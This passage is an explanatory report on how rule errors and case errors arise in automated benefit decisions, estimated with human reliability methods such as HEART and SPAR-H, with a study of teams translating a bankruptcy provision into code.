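# How staff experience, workload and legal knowledge affect errors in automated benefit decisions, and what this means for human oversight

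## How a rules-based benefit decision is made, and where people can make it wrong

Social law covers social insurance, social assistance and related benefits, such as unemployment pay, disability pensions and child allowances. The agencies that apply it decide very large numbers of similar cases, and for decades they have used software for part or all of the work. Sweden has paid its general child allowance through a fully automatic process since 1979, according to *Striking the Balance* (Enqvist, 2023). *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* (Timmer and Rietveld, 2019) reports that the Dutch employee insurance agency, tax authority and social insurance bank redistribute over 150 billion euros a year, mainly through such processes.

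An automated decision is a decision on someone's case that software makes or proposes, whether or not a person confirms it. It is wrong if the outcome differs from what the law requires when correctly applied to the true facts, so overpayments and underpayments are both errors. Developers and caseworkers can both make a decision wrong. Developers, who include legal analysts as well as programmers, specify, code, test and update the rules. Caseworkers are the officials who enter facts, read the output and confirm, change or explain the decision.

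### Kinds of software and degrees of automation

Most of this software is rules-based, meaning that it applies explicit if-then rules and formulas written by people. Such a system changes only when a person changes it, and the same input always gives the same output. A learned model instead processes new cases using statistical patterns that a training procedure found in past data. Enqvist points out that one false value does not always matter much to a statistical model, whereas in a rules-based system it can directly affect the result. However, Timmer and Rietveld note that specialists can trace how a rules-based system reached its result, which they often cannot do with a neural network.

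Rules-based systems dominated Swedish public administration when the national audit office examined it in 2020, and Enqvist knew of no agency there that used machine learning for fully automated formal decisions. The range of systems in Europe has since widened. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from the eight-country AUTO-WELF research project, covers systems ranging from static decision trees to chatbots built on large language models.

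Under full automation, the software issues the decision without an official checking it first. Under decision support, the software calculates or proposes something and a caseworker completes the decision. Timmer and Rietveld argue that full automation works only where the data are objective and available and the choices are binary, such as above or below a certain age or income. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses both approaches. Its software handles about 99% of dental subsidy cases without human involvement, though all the agency's systems have built-in stops for problems such as missing data. The agency automated only part of the sickness benefit process because it judged that working capacity needs an individual assessment.

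Officials also made unsound decisions before computers were introduced. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes Dutch student-grant officials who gave a girl less than a boy on the ground that she could sew her own clothes. It also cites research that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. Automation removes some errors and moves the opportunity for others, largely from the officials who handle individual cases to the people who design the system.

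### One claim from statute to appeal

In this invented example, Anna works part-time and applies in June for an income supplement. Under the statute, a single person receives half the amount by which their monthly income falls below 1,600 euros. The statute defines income as average monthly wages over the three calendar months before the claim, excluding holiday pay. Anna earned 1,200 euros a month in March, April and May, plus 600 euros in holiday pay in May. She is therefore entitled to 200 euros a month.

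**Statute.** Ministry drafters and legislators wrote that sentence. They needed to know what other statutes mean by "income" and which facts an agency can find out. If they leave a term vague, nobody at a later stage can be sure of applying it correctly.

**Specification.** A legal analyst at the agency turns the sentence into written instructions on which payments count, which months to use, how to round, and what to do when a month is missing. This involves interpreting the law, so Bovens and Zouridis treat system designers as the successors of the officials who once had discretion over individual cases. The analyst needs to know the statute, its exceptions and the case law. If the analyst leaves out the three words about holiday pay, the instructions will be wrong.

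**Code.** A programmer writes the rule as "if X, then Y, else Z", the form that *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems* (Pel, 2022) gives for Dutch benefits. The programmer can introduce an error into the code or faithfully copy one from the specification. Testing catches coding errors more readily than specification errors, because code that follows a faulty specification will pass if the tester takes the expected answers from that specification. To spot words missing from the specification, someone on the team has to go back to the statute.

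**Register data.** When Anna applies, the system fetches her wages from a payroll register that employers fill in. The figure can be wrong because her employer misreported it or because a developer picked the wrong field. An error in a register can affect many organisations, since the Dutch wage register that Pel describes serves about 1,100 others. Timmer and Rietveld report research by the legal scholar Marlies van Eck on "chain decisions", in which one agency builds on another's data. Agencies may treat a wrong entry as true until someone corrects it, even one that lists a living person as dead.

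Anna's employer filed late, so her April wage is missing and a caseworker types it in from her payslip. The caseworker also picks a household type from a list. If Anna's brother has slept on her sofa since March, it may be unclear whether she still counts as single for this benefit. To choose correctly, the caseworker must know both the facts and what each household type means in law. Enqvist distinguishes factual accuracy from "structural accuracy", meaning that information is in the standard form software can process. A person reading a letter can take an unusual living arrangement into account, but the software receives only the household type the caseworker chose.

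**Output and confirmation.** The system calculates an amount. Some agencies then require a caseworker, known as a human in the loop, to review or confirm the amount before it takes effect. The caseworker can override it, but needs some independent idea of the right answer to know when to do so. The typical mistake at this stage is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking independently.

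By the early 1980s Dutch student-grant officers were formally responsible for each decision, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's proposal. That is what automation bias would look like from outside. It isn't proof of it, because an officer who had checked and agreed, or who had no time to check, would have pressed the same button. (What the law demands of a person in that position is a separate matter.)

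**Notice.** The software fills in a letter template that a member of staff wrote. The writer has to know which facts a claimant needs to check the result. If the letter gives the amount but not how the agency calculated her income, Anna can't tell whether the agency counted her holiday pay.

**Objection and appeal.** If Anna objects, legal staff at the agency review the case, and a court can review it after them. In the Dutch student-grant system after 1986, the objection stage was the first point at which a person assessed an application. The reviewer has to start from the statute, because rerunning the software will only produce the same figure. Courts sometimes rule on the code itself. A Dutch administrative court, for example, rejected the way developers had translated the travel-expenses scheme into the student finance system. But this only happens if someone brings a case, and van Eck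 found that the underlying decision rules are often not available in a form that anyone can assess.

### Rule errors and case errors

A rule error is a mistake in the coded rules, and it repeats in every case the rule touches. A case error is a mistake in one case, such as a wrong entry or a wrong reading of that person's facts. Anna's claim can go wrong either way:

| | March | April | May | Average | Supplement |
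| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decision | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Rule error: the code includes holiday pay | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 100 |
| Case error: the caseworker types 2,100 for April | 1,200 | 2,100 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 50 |

The typing mistake costs Anna more than the coding mistake, but it affects only her. The coding mistake reduces the supplement of everyone who received holiday pay in the three months before claiming. With 5,000 people in Anna's position, the total loss is half a million euros a month.

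The data-entry error is also easier to find, because anyone who compares the payslip with the screen will see the 2,100. With the rule error, the entries and arithmetic are all correct, so the checker has to know that holiday pay doesn't count and notice that the system counted it. Even then, an override corrects only Anna's case. The other 4,999 stay wrong until someone changes the code and reopens the old decisions.

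Problems with register data can be case errors or rule errors. It is a case error if Anna's employer reports the wrong wage, but a rule error if a developer has linked the system to a field that includes holiday pay, even though each entry in the register is correct. If an employer misreports wages for its whole workforce, the resulting case errors share a single cause and can look much like a rule error at first glance.

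A Dutch example shows how an error can repeat across many decisions. An amended version of the Wajong, the law on benefits for people who became disabled when young, took effect on 1 January 2021. Around the middle of that year, recipients reported much lower payments. According to Pel, an analysis by the ministry and the employee insurance agency found 400 cases in which the amendment had wrongly lowered the benefit, and 300 people who received too much. Pel links the underpayments to a problem with a guaranteed amount and treats them as a case of processing that had not kept up with the law.

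### Why social law is hard to apply

Anna's rule fits in two lines, but real rules add exceptions to a simple test like hers. To qualify for Dutch unemployment benefit, a person must have worked in 26 of the previous 36 weeks. That is easy to code, but different rules apply if the person was ill or pregnant during that time. Some legal terms can't be reduced to a test. Bovens and Zouridis distinguish law with an if-then structure, which translates easily into decision trees, from law that only lists the interests an official must weigh.

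When legislators change a benefit, they often create a transitional scheme that keeps existing recipients under the old rules while new claimants fall under the new ones. Pel describes such groups and their information systems existing side by side for years. Developers have to maintain both versions and the test that determines which one applies to each person, and caseworkers have to know which one applies to the person on the telephone.

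The same word can also have several meanings. Pel reports that the Dutch employee insurance agency and tax authority define "day wage" differently, though they constantly exchange wage data. A developer who reuses another agency's figure therefore has to check how that agency defines it, because the definition can't be inferred from the field name.

Finally, benefits affect one another. A government research assignment in the Staatscourant (2022), the Dutch official gazette, describes schemes that developed largely separately but interact, with outcomes that citizens, employers and the agencies themselves often find hard to understand and predict. The Dutch inspectorate for tax, benefits and customs, the IBTD, likewise observes that tax, allowances, social security and municipal schemes often affect each other unintentionally. One recipient whom Pel interviewed started working more hours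 a week, and two agencies then each recovered money. The double recovery turned out to be unjust, but by then the person was already in debt restructuring. Pel's account is based on thirteen interviews, only three of them with people who receive the Wajong benefit, so it can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

Two agencies can each apply their own statute correctly, yet their decisions together can leave a person worse off than any legislator intended. Neither decision is wrong in the strict sense, and checking either one alone will not reveal the problem.

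### Experience, workload and legal knowledge

Whether a developer or caseworker makes one of these mistakes, or notices somebody else's, plausibly depends on three things about them and their job.

Experience is the most ambiguous of the three, because "ten years' experience" can mean years in the job, years with the present system, or years of deciding cases without one. A caseworker who joined after automation may know every screen but never have calculated a benefit by hand. A colleague with twenty years in the job may be a beginner on software introduced last month. Similarly, a developer may have programmed for many years without ever working on benefits.

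Workload is the amount of work relative to the time available for it. For a caseworker, this can be measured in cases per day and minutes per case, and for a developer, in legal changes per release date. Legal knowledge means knowing the rules, their exceptions and their connections with other statutes, and being able to tell which of them apply to a set of facts. It overlaps with experience, but people can acquire it separately, so a recent law graduate may have plenty of it in the first week on the job. Experience doesn't guarantee it, since a long-serving official may have misread the same rule for years.

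Staff experience, workload and legal knowledge vary together so much that a difference in error rates can't safely be attributed to any one of them. Long-serving staff have usually learned more law, but managers may also give them harder cases, so the most capable staff can have the highest error rates. A new system affects all three factors at once. In the eight countries that AUTO-WELF studied, automation often brought caseworkers additional tasks and stress, and many felt that they were losing their knowledge of the field. If errors rise after such a change, comparing error counts from before and after can't show whether the cause is time pressure, unfamiliar software or fading knowledge.

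Automation also changes the mix of cases that caseworkers handle. Pel reports an estimate from an IT adviser at the Dutch employee insurance agency that 80% of cases are straightforward and 20% are complex. Suppose a caseworker gets 1% of the straightforward cases and 10% of the complex ones wrong. On the full mix, they make 2.8 errors per hundred cases. If software takes over all the straightforward cases, the same caseworker makes 10 errors per hundred, even though their fatigue and knowledge haven't changed.

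Calculating error risk with experience and time pressure as separate inputs requires better evidence than office statistics. The clearest comparison would test the legal knowledge of people with different amounts of experience, then give them identical files under the same time limit.

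## Turning experience and time pressure into a chance of error

Without such a comparison, estimating how many wrong decisions come from rushed or inexperienced staff requires assuming how time pressure and inexperience are linked to errors, then working out the consequences. Pel's Delft master's thesis, which also covers the Wajong underpayments, sketches a way to do this for Dutch benefits. The sketch includes scores for staff but no error rates. Engineers who assess hazardous plants have published error rates, but for very different work.

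### A simulated benefits agency

Pel's design is for an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate individuals, called agents, each follow their own rules while the modeller watches what patterns arise. The aim was to find out how a small problem in one part of the benefit system grows into larger problems elsewhere. Some of the agents are citizens. The others work for the tax authority or for UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency:

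| Agent | Scores from 0 to 1 | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Experience | Calculate a benefit with the software, question its output, report a problem, petition for a change in the law |
| ICT employee | Experience in social law, experience in software development | Order a new or amended system, pass on feedback |
| Developer | Work pressure, experience in social law | Change the system, "make a mistake in social law" |

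The developer's mistake is a yes-or-no variable. To run the simulation, a programmer would need a formula that turns a work pressure of, say, 0.8 and a legal experience of 0.3 into a probability of "yes", and Pel doesn't give one. Caseworkers also have no score for work pressure, and developers have none for experience in software. Pel lists one effect of work pressure on developers, which is that it can create a waiting list for new systems and so delay changes to the software. Pel doesn't specify how much work pressure raises the chance of a mistake.

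The simulation would advance one month at a time for at least 24 months. When legislators amend a law, ICT employees at both organisations check whether the amendment concerns them and, if it does, order a new or amended system. The developer checks whether there is capacity for the work and then changes the software. Caseworkers use the changed software to process applications, which changes citizens' payments. Some citizens complain, and a caseworker who receives a complaint may petition for a change in the law.

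The design also covers an ordinary year, in which UWV recalculates benefits four times and the tax authority once. Because they work to different calendars, both can reclaim money from the same citizen. Each reclaim can raise the citizen's frustration, which is also scored from 0 to 1. Past a certain threshold, the citizen may give up the benefit.

Pel wrote all of this as a pseudo-code outline and never ran it. Pel could not replay one recipient's history without details of how the agencies work internally, some of which the agencies treat as classified. The replay would also have been circular, because that recipient's account had influenced the design.

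The other check was a telephone call with a UWV employee. This reviewer liked that the design showed work pressure affecting quality and waiting times, and suggested that such a model could show the ministry how rushed work affects citizens. But in Pel's summary, the reviewer found it "so oversimplified that it might lose its purpose". The design covered only money and left out the insurance physicians, labour experts and reintegration staff whom many claimants deal with. The reviewer also doubted whether a model built on fixed rules could represent the discretion officials use. After the call, Pel added several caseworkers with different levels of experience to illustrate that a skilled employee still matters when software does part of the job. Pel concluded that the design in its current form could not show how the larger problems arise.

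The design lacks a formula for turning experience and time pressure into a chance of error, but it is still useful as a list of what a working model would need. It separates the developer's mistake from the caseworker's opportunity to question the result, and puts a delay between them.

### Error rates from hazardous industries

Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task. In two of its methods, HEART and SPAR-H, the analyst multiplies a base error rate for the type of task by factors for the conditions under which the person performs it.

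HEART stands for Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the human-factors specialist J. C. Williams proposed in 1985. It has nine generic task types, each with a base rate, and 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges what proportion of the worst case applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

error probability = base rate × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

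M is the maximum multiplier for a condition and A is the proportion that applies. The bracket equals 1 when A is 0, so the condition has no effect, and it equals M when A is 1.

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) estimates that unfamiliarity with a task can multiply the chance of error by up to about 17, and time pressure by up to about 11. HEART's figure for inexperience is 3. Inexperience means that the person is new to the work. Unfamiliarity means that the situation is new or rare, so even the most experienced official is unfamiliar with a transitional scheme that began on Monday.

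Suppose a caseworker types wages from payslips. HEART's base rate for a routine, highly practised, rapid task is 0.02, or two errors in a hundred. An analyst judges that the time shortage is 20% of the worst case and the inexperience 50%:

- Time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3
- Inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- Error probability: 0.02 × 3 × 2 = 0.12

At that rate, 12 entries in a hundred would be wrong. If a colleague put the time shortage at 40% of the worst possible instead of 20%, its multiplier would become 5 and the chance of error would rise to 0.20. The answer depends heavily on the analyst's judgement because no instrument measures this percentage.

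HEART's proportions and Pel's scores both run from 0 to 1, so a modeller could put a developer's work pressure of 0.2 straight into HEART's formula and triple the chance of a mistake. The simulation would run, but the result could still be wrong, because Pel never defines what working conditions a score of 0.2 represents.

SPAR-H is a method from the American nuclear industry. As Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory explain, it has separate base rates for cognitive and action-oriented tasks and multipliers for eight "performance shaping factors". The base rates are 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is going on, and 0.001 for action. Deciding whether Anna's brother makes her household a shared one is closer to diagnosis, and typing in her April wage is closer to action. The multipliers for the conditions that matter most here are:

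| Condition | HEART | SPAR-H, diagnosis | SPAR-H, action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time shortage | Up to 11 | 10 if time is barely adequate | 10 if time is barely adequate |
| Inexperience | Up to 3 | 10 for low experience or training | 3 for low experience or training |
| Unfamiliarity | Up to 17 | No separate factor | No separate factor |

SPAR-H analysts set the error probability to 1 if there is too little time to do the task at all. Some factors can also lower the base rate, such as high experience, which halves it.

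The two methods give fairly similar results for time, but their results for inexperience in diagnosis differ by a factor of more than three. Neither method includes legal knowledge, so an analyst would have to treat it as a form of experience or training, although long service doesn't guarantee that staff know the law.

### How far the numbers can travel

Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources to check HEART's multipliers. They kept studies with usable error counts, at least ten participants per condition, and a sample representative of working people. Only 180 papers qualified. They then used expert judgement to estimate a worst case for each condition from the way the results clustered.

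They judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a condition passed if new evidence supported it or if no new evidence challenged it, and Williams was reviewing his own method. Still, they revised six multipliers, some by a lot. The multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures rose from 1.2 to 3, which is relevant to an office where "day wage" means different things in different systems. They also added distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4. They think the research leaves little doubt that these conditions affect performance, but the size of the effect is still an open question.

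Bell and Williams list nuclear power, healthcare, rail, aviation, the process industries and offshore engineering as fields where HEART has been used, but not benefits casework. They say the method suits any industry where human reliability matters, but they also cite a project that tailored it to the railways, so at least some users thought the general version needed adjusting. The closest application to casework they mention is an analysis of data-entry errors in radiotherapy. Most of SPAR-H's multipliers go back to THERP, an older method that also came out of nuclear safety.

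There are good reasons to expect benefit work to differ from control-room work. In SPAR-H, "available time" means the time a crew has to diagnose and act on an abnormal event. Caseworkers are usually short of time because they have a daily quota of ordinary files, and they can respond by checking less, postponing hard cases or working late. A control-room operator who makes a mistake may see a reading change or hear an alarm, whereas a caseworker who picks the wrong household type sees a plausible amount on the screen and moves on to the next file.

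An agency could estimate its own base rates by having legal specialists decide a random sample of files again from the original evidence, without seeing the first result, and count the errors by type of task. To get multipliers, it would need to compare new and experienced staff on identical files under different time limits. Until it has done both, it can use the published numbers to construct scenarios, but shouldn't use them to forecast its own error rate.

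### From error rates to wrong decisions

An error probability tells an agency how often a person slips. To find out how many wrong decisions reach claimants, it also has to know how many errors someone catches first and, for a mistake in the code, how many cases the mistake touches. The two types of error need different formulas:

case errors left = N × p × (1 − d)

rule errors left = N × s × t × (1 − c)

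N is the number of decisions a year. In the formula for case errors, p is the chance of an error in one case and d is the share of those errors that someone catches. In the formula for rule errors, which covers a single faulty rule, s is the share of cases the rule affects, t is the fraction of the year during which the rule is faulty, and c is the share of affected decisions that someone catches.

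Take an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, spread evenly over the months. All the numbers here are invented. Caseworkers make an error in 2% of cases and the agency catches half of them:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1,000

One faulty rule touches 5% of cases and runs for half a year. Caseworkers catch the wrong result in 20% of those cases:

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2,000

The agency ends the year with 1,000 scattered errors from caseworkers' uncaught slips and 2,000 identical errors from a single mistake by a developer. Different inputs could easily reverse the order. For example, a rule that touched 1% of cases would leave only 400 wrong decisions.

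The rule-error formula applies to a fault that already exists. To account for developers' working conditions, it also needs the expected number of faults a year, which is the number of rule changes multiplied by q, the chance that a change is faulty. With 20 changes a year and a q of 5%, the agency can expect one faulty rule a year. If each fault causes 2,000 wrong decisions, the expected total is also 2,000 a year.

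But the number of faulty rules can differ from the average of one in any particular year. If the changes are independent, there is a 36% chance of no faulty rule and a 26% chance of two or more. The total could be zero one year and 4,000 the next, so a year without a faulty rule is weak evidence that an agency's developers are working safely. The number of case errors varies much less. If they are independent too, it would stay between about 940 and 1,060 in roughly nineteen years out of twenty.

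Experience, workload and legal knowledge affect different inputs, and the same factor can affect several of them:

| | Through caseworkers | Through developers |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Slips made (p), slips caught (d) | Faulty changes (q) |
| Workload | Slips made (p), slips caught (d), rule errors caught (c) | Faulty changes (q), time until repair (t) |
| Legal knowledge | Wrong classifications (p), rule errors caught (c) | Faulty changes (q) |

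Suppose the agency gives its caseworkers less time, their slips triple from 2% to 6%, as in the HEART example, and the agency catches only a quarter of them. Uncaught case errors then rise from 1,000 to 4,500. If the share of rule errors caught also falls from 20% to 10%, the faulty rule leaves 2,250 wrong decisions instead of 2,000. This second increase is small because caseworkers caught few rule errors even when they had more time.

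Pressure on developers works through q and t. If a backlog adds three months before the repair, the same faulty rule leaves 3,000 wrong decisions. If haste also doubles the chance of a faulty change, the agency can expect two such rules and 6,000 wrong decisions. Making caseworkers more knowledgeable, so that they catch 40% of the affected cases instead of 20%, would bring the original 2,000 down to only 1,500. (This assumes that each catch corrects one decision. If caseworkers' reports reach the developers, t falls as well.)

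Combining HEART with these formulas can count the effect of time pressure twice. HEART defines its time condition as a shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors, so the multiplier of 3 may already include errors that the caseworker would have noticed with more time. Lowering d as well makes sense only if d represents a later check, such as a colleague's review, rather than the caseworker's own checking.

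### Why multiplying can mislead

Applying all three of HEART's maximum multipliers to the routine task gives 0.02 × 11 × 3 × 17, or about 11.2, even though a probability can't exceed 1. An analyst can cap the result at 1, but the overshoot suggests that multiplication stops working well before the product reaches 1.

SPAR-H has a correction for this, which analysts apply when three or more factors are adverse. If F is the product of the multipliers:

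error probability = (base rate × F) ÷ [base rate × (F − 1) + 1]

The correction can lower the calculated probability of error when a task becomes harder. An inexperienced person with barely adequate time for diagnosis has an error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1. If the task is also highly complex, which has a multiplier of 5, there are three adverse factors, so the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.83.

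Even when the totals stay below 1, the factors may not act separately. For example, experienced caseworkers might get 1% of files wrong when they have enough time and 3% when rushed, while new caseworkers with enough time get 2% wrong. Multiplying the two effects gives 6% for rushed new caseworkers. But the true figure could be 12% if newcomers rely on written instructions that they have no time to consult when rushed. It could instead be 4% if newcomers make more mistakes mainly because they are slow, which leaves them short of time even on a normal schedule. Inexperience and time shortage would then be partly the same problem. The first three rates are consistent with either explanation, so only testing rushed newcomers can show which is right.

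A multiplier is even less suitable for legal knowledge. A caseworker who doesn't know that holiday pay is excluded will miss the faulty rule in Anna's case whether the agency allows two minutes or twenty. One who does know might catch it in 60% of cases with enough time and 20% in a rush, so extra time adds 40 percentage points only for the caseworker who knows about the exclusion. A formula with a single multiplier for time would spread that gain over both caseworkers and overstate how much a longer review helps the one who doesn't.

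Multiplying a whole office's average multipliers can also understate its error rate, because inexperience and time pressure may affect the same people. Suppose half the staff are experienced and have enough time, so both their multipliers are 1. The other half are new and work at the busiest desks, with multipliers of 2 for inexperience and 3 for time pressure. The office averages are 1.5 and 2, which multiply to 3, but the average of each person's combined multiplier is 3.5. On a base rate of 2%, an analyst using the office averages would report 6% when the real rate was 7%. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) addresses a related problem in SPAR-H, where correlation between the factors affects the multipliers themselves.

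The nuclear field hasn't settled on multiplication either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gathered human-error data from nuclear and other work into 27 tables to support a newer method called IDHEAS-ECA. With this method, analysts add up the amounts by which most of the multipliers exceed 1, instead of multiplying them. The commission also paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA includes such factors in an error probability.

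In the payslip example, multiplying 3 by 2 gives 6, which makes the error probability 12%. Adding the excesses over 1 gives 1 + 2 + 1, or 4, which lowers it to 8%. If the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and catches half the errors, 6,000 wrong decisions remain with multiplication and 4,000 with addition. An agency without data on rushed newcomers would do better to publish both figures than to pick one.

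## Mistakes of law made when statutes are turned into code

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) recorded the screens and conversations of fifteen small teams as they turned a provision of US bankruptcy law into software. Thirteen teams built software that gave wrong or incomplete legal advice, and most of the participants were willing to put their tool on a public website. The researchers could often trace a wrong answer to the moment when somebody misread a sentence or misunderstood a colleague. Because the study used bankruptcy law, its results don't give an error rate for benefit systems, but an agency could estimate how often its own rule changes are faulty by watching developers code a provision and comparing the result with the law.

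### From provision to program

A single legal provision seldom contains all the law it depends on, so developers who turn it into code must also read the provisions it refers to. For *Talking About Algorithms*, Geirbo and Røste (2023) interviewed five developers, product managers and caseworkers at NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, who were working on a rules-based system for a benefit for parents of sick children. Chapter 9 of the National Insurance Act covers the benefit but repeatedly refers to chapter 8, on sick pay. A caseworker can follow these references by turning to chapter 8, but a developer has to work out which parts of it apply to these parents and write them into the program. A developer who doesn't know the act well may not notice that anything is missing.

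Then somebody has to decide what the statute's words mean. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity. The first is grammatical. If Anna's statute excluded "holiday pay and bonuses paid in December", the phrase "paid in December" could apply to the bonuses alone or to the holiday pay as well. The second is structural, as when two articles give different amounts for the same thing. Merigoux thinks drafters can fix both fairly easily by making the text more precise. The third, conceptual ambiguity, is harder to fix because legislators often leave a term open on purpose. A claimant can argue in court for a favourable reading of such a term, but once a developer has coded one reading, the system applies it to everyone. A programmer without legal training may not realise that there is a choice, and so may not ask which reading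 to use.

Each statutory term also needs a data field. At NAV, a parent who cuts a job by half can claim for the loss, which is easy to calculate from the old and new wages. But one developer asked how to calculate a 20% loss for someone who had no job. The team found that the previous system had no category for some groups of people.

Developers have to put exceptions in order, because a program carries out one instruction after another. Suppose the statute that gives Anna 200 euros also caps the supplement at 150 and halves it for people with savings, and Anna has savings. If the program applies the cap first, she gets 75 euros. If it halves first, she gets 100. The two rules may be in different chapters with nothing to show which comes first, so the developer has to know how officials and courts have read them. A developer at NAV described another problem, in which provisions cancelled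 each other out. The team noticed this only when it tried to enter both. Geirbo and Røste warn that programmers may then decide for themselves which rule gives way, without realising how much they have decided and without leaving a trace.

Finally, the team tests the program. A test case is a set of facts together with the answer the program should give. Merigoux saw several parts of the French administration rely mainly on test cases, and lawyers take to them easily because they are used to applying law to facts. Testing is difficult because there are so many possible cases. The French income tax program has thousands of input variables. Even twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations, and a lawyer has to work out the right answer to each test by hand. Legal knowledge matters as much here as at the start, because a test is unreliable if the lawyer's answer is wrong.

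### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy provision

Escher and colleagues gave every team the same extract from section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy frees people from many of their debts, but this section lists those they must still repay. The extract included three kinds: debts from fraud or theft, child support and alimony, and obligations to repay student aid. A debtor can still be freed from the student debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

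The researchers chose this extract because it contains both settled and open questions of law. No court disputes that a judge must assess each kind of debt separately, but "undue hardship" has no fixed meaning, and US courts use two competing standards for it. Most follow the stricter one, named Brunner after a court case, which requires debtors to prove that they can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this will last, and that they have tried in good faith to pay.

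Nineteen computer scientists and six law students took part between April and December 2021. Five computer scientists worked alone and eight worked in pairs, making nine teams without legal training. The other six each worked with a law student. The computer scientists were advanced undergraduates or recent graduates with industry experience. The law students were in their second or third year and had done professional legal work. Everyone worked remotely and could use the internet freely. Each team had up to five hours to build a small web tool that asks a layperson questions and predicts whether the section applies to them.

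To assess the tools, the researchers invented debtors with different combinations of debts and checked the advice each one would get. For example, a man who owes child support and a student loan can't escape the child support, but he may be able to escape the loan. In some of the tools, answering "yes" to child support ended the questions, so he would never have learned that he might be able to escape the loan.

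| | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| **The three debts** | | |
| Correct and complete advice | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or incomplete advice | 8 | 5 |
| **"Undue hardship"** | | |
| Left out, so that no student debt is escapable | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated for the user to interpret | 6 | 0 |
| Defined from an unrelated law | 2 | 0 |
| Replaced by a stricter test than the courts use | 0 | 5 |
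| Referred to an outside lawyer | 0 | 1 |

All thirteen failures were in the settled part of the provision. This casts some doubt on the common advice, which Escher and colleagues trace to the legal scholar Harry Surden, that law is suitable for software where its outcomes are predictable. The rule that each debt stands alone is about as predictable as a legal rule can be, and most of the teams still coded something else.

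The computer scientists' mistakes came mostly from how they read the statute. They spent a median of seven minutes on legal research, compared with 31 for the law students, and tended to assume that they needed only the text of the extract. Several teams concluded that people could cancel a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right but coded it anyway. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy.

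The law students made no false statements when they talked about the law directly, and several explained correctly how the debts relate, but this knowledge did not make it into the code. Most of them wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partner. These often didn't specify whether the questions should continue or stop after a particular answer, so the programmer had to guess. Programmers also stuck to the written version when the law student later corrected it aloud. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool was jumping to the wrong question, but the programmer replied that the fault must be in the outline, and they did not pursue it further. Half the law students took no part in testing.

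The two professions made different mistakes with "undue hardship". None of the nine computer science teams recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Three came across the Brunner standard and ignored it, and two copied a definition from disability law that was about employers, not debtors. All six law students saw the ambiguity, but five of them then narrowed the term because they thought a computer needed clear-cut rules. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, even though courts have cancelled the loans of people who weren't in poverty. Another tool had users report whether they could afford food, water and basic necessities, whereas judges also allow a debtor small recreation, such as a television or a pet.

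More legal knowledge would not have prevented this last mistake, because the students knew the courts' standards and departed from them to suit the software. The equivalent in a benefit system would be an analyst replacing an assessment of need with an income limit, so that everyone just above the limit loses out.

### What the comparison can and can't support

The groups in the table are too small to show whether adding a law student helps. One of the six mixed teams succeeded, compared with one of the nine teams without a law student, and a single extra success would have changed the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from under 1% to 64% with a law student and from under 1% to 48% without one, so a law student might make a large difference or none. Adding one does not guarantee success, since five of the six mixed teams failed.

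Lack of time probably does not explain the errors. Every team finished with at least half an hour to spare, and computer scientists who worked alone took an average of 88 minutes over the main task. The teams stopped because they thought they had finished, so more time would have helped only if something had prompted them to doubt their reading of the statute. Deadlines in real projects can still lead to more errors.

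Afterwards, each participant answered two questions about how others might use the tool. Sixteen of the nineteen computer scientists and four of the six law students would have put it on a legal advice website. Fifteen computer scientists, but no law students, would also have let an overloaded court use it, with clerks without legal training recording its output as the official outcome. Only three computer scientists had worked on a correct tool, and one of them refused the court use, so at least thirteen of the fifteen agreed to let a court use incorrect software. An agency therefore can't treat a developer's confidence as a sign that the law in the code is right.

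Two computer scientists discussed the law at length with their partners, and both refused to let the tool decide cases. In one of these teams, the law student spent more than twenty minutes explaining the statute. In another team, the explanation took less than a minute, and the programmer was eager to reduce the judges' workload. Longer explanations may make programmers more cautious, though two people are too few to show this.

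A benefits agency's error rate could be higher or lower than the experiment's because the conditions differ. The participants were students or recent graduates who worked for a single session, and nobody required them to analyse requirements or write systematic tests. Escher and colleagues think their set-up resembles volunteer projects and legal hackathons more than a company that has refined its tax software for decades. They also caution that the results are less informative about civil-law countries, because US law relies heavily on court decisions. But the extract was only a few lines long, while a benefit scheme has far more provisions and its developers usually have to fit each change into an old system.

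### When the statute itself is unclear

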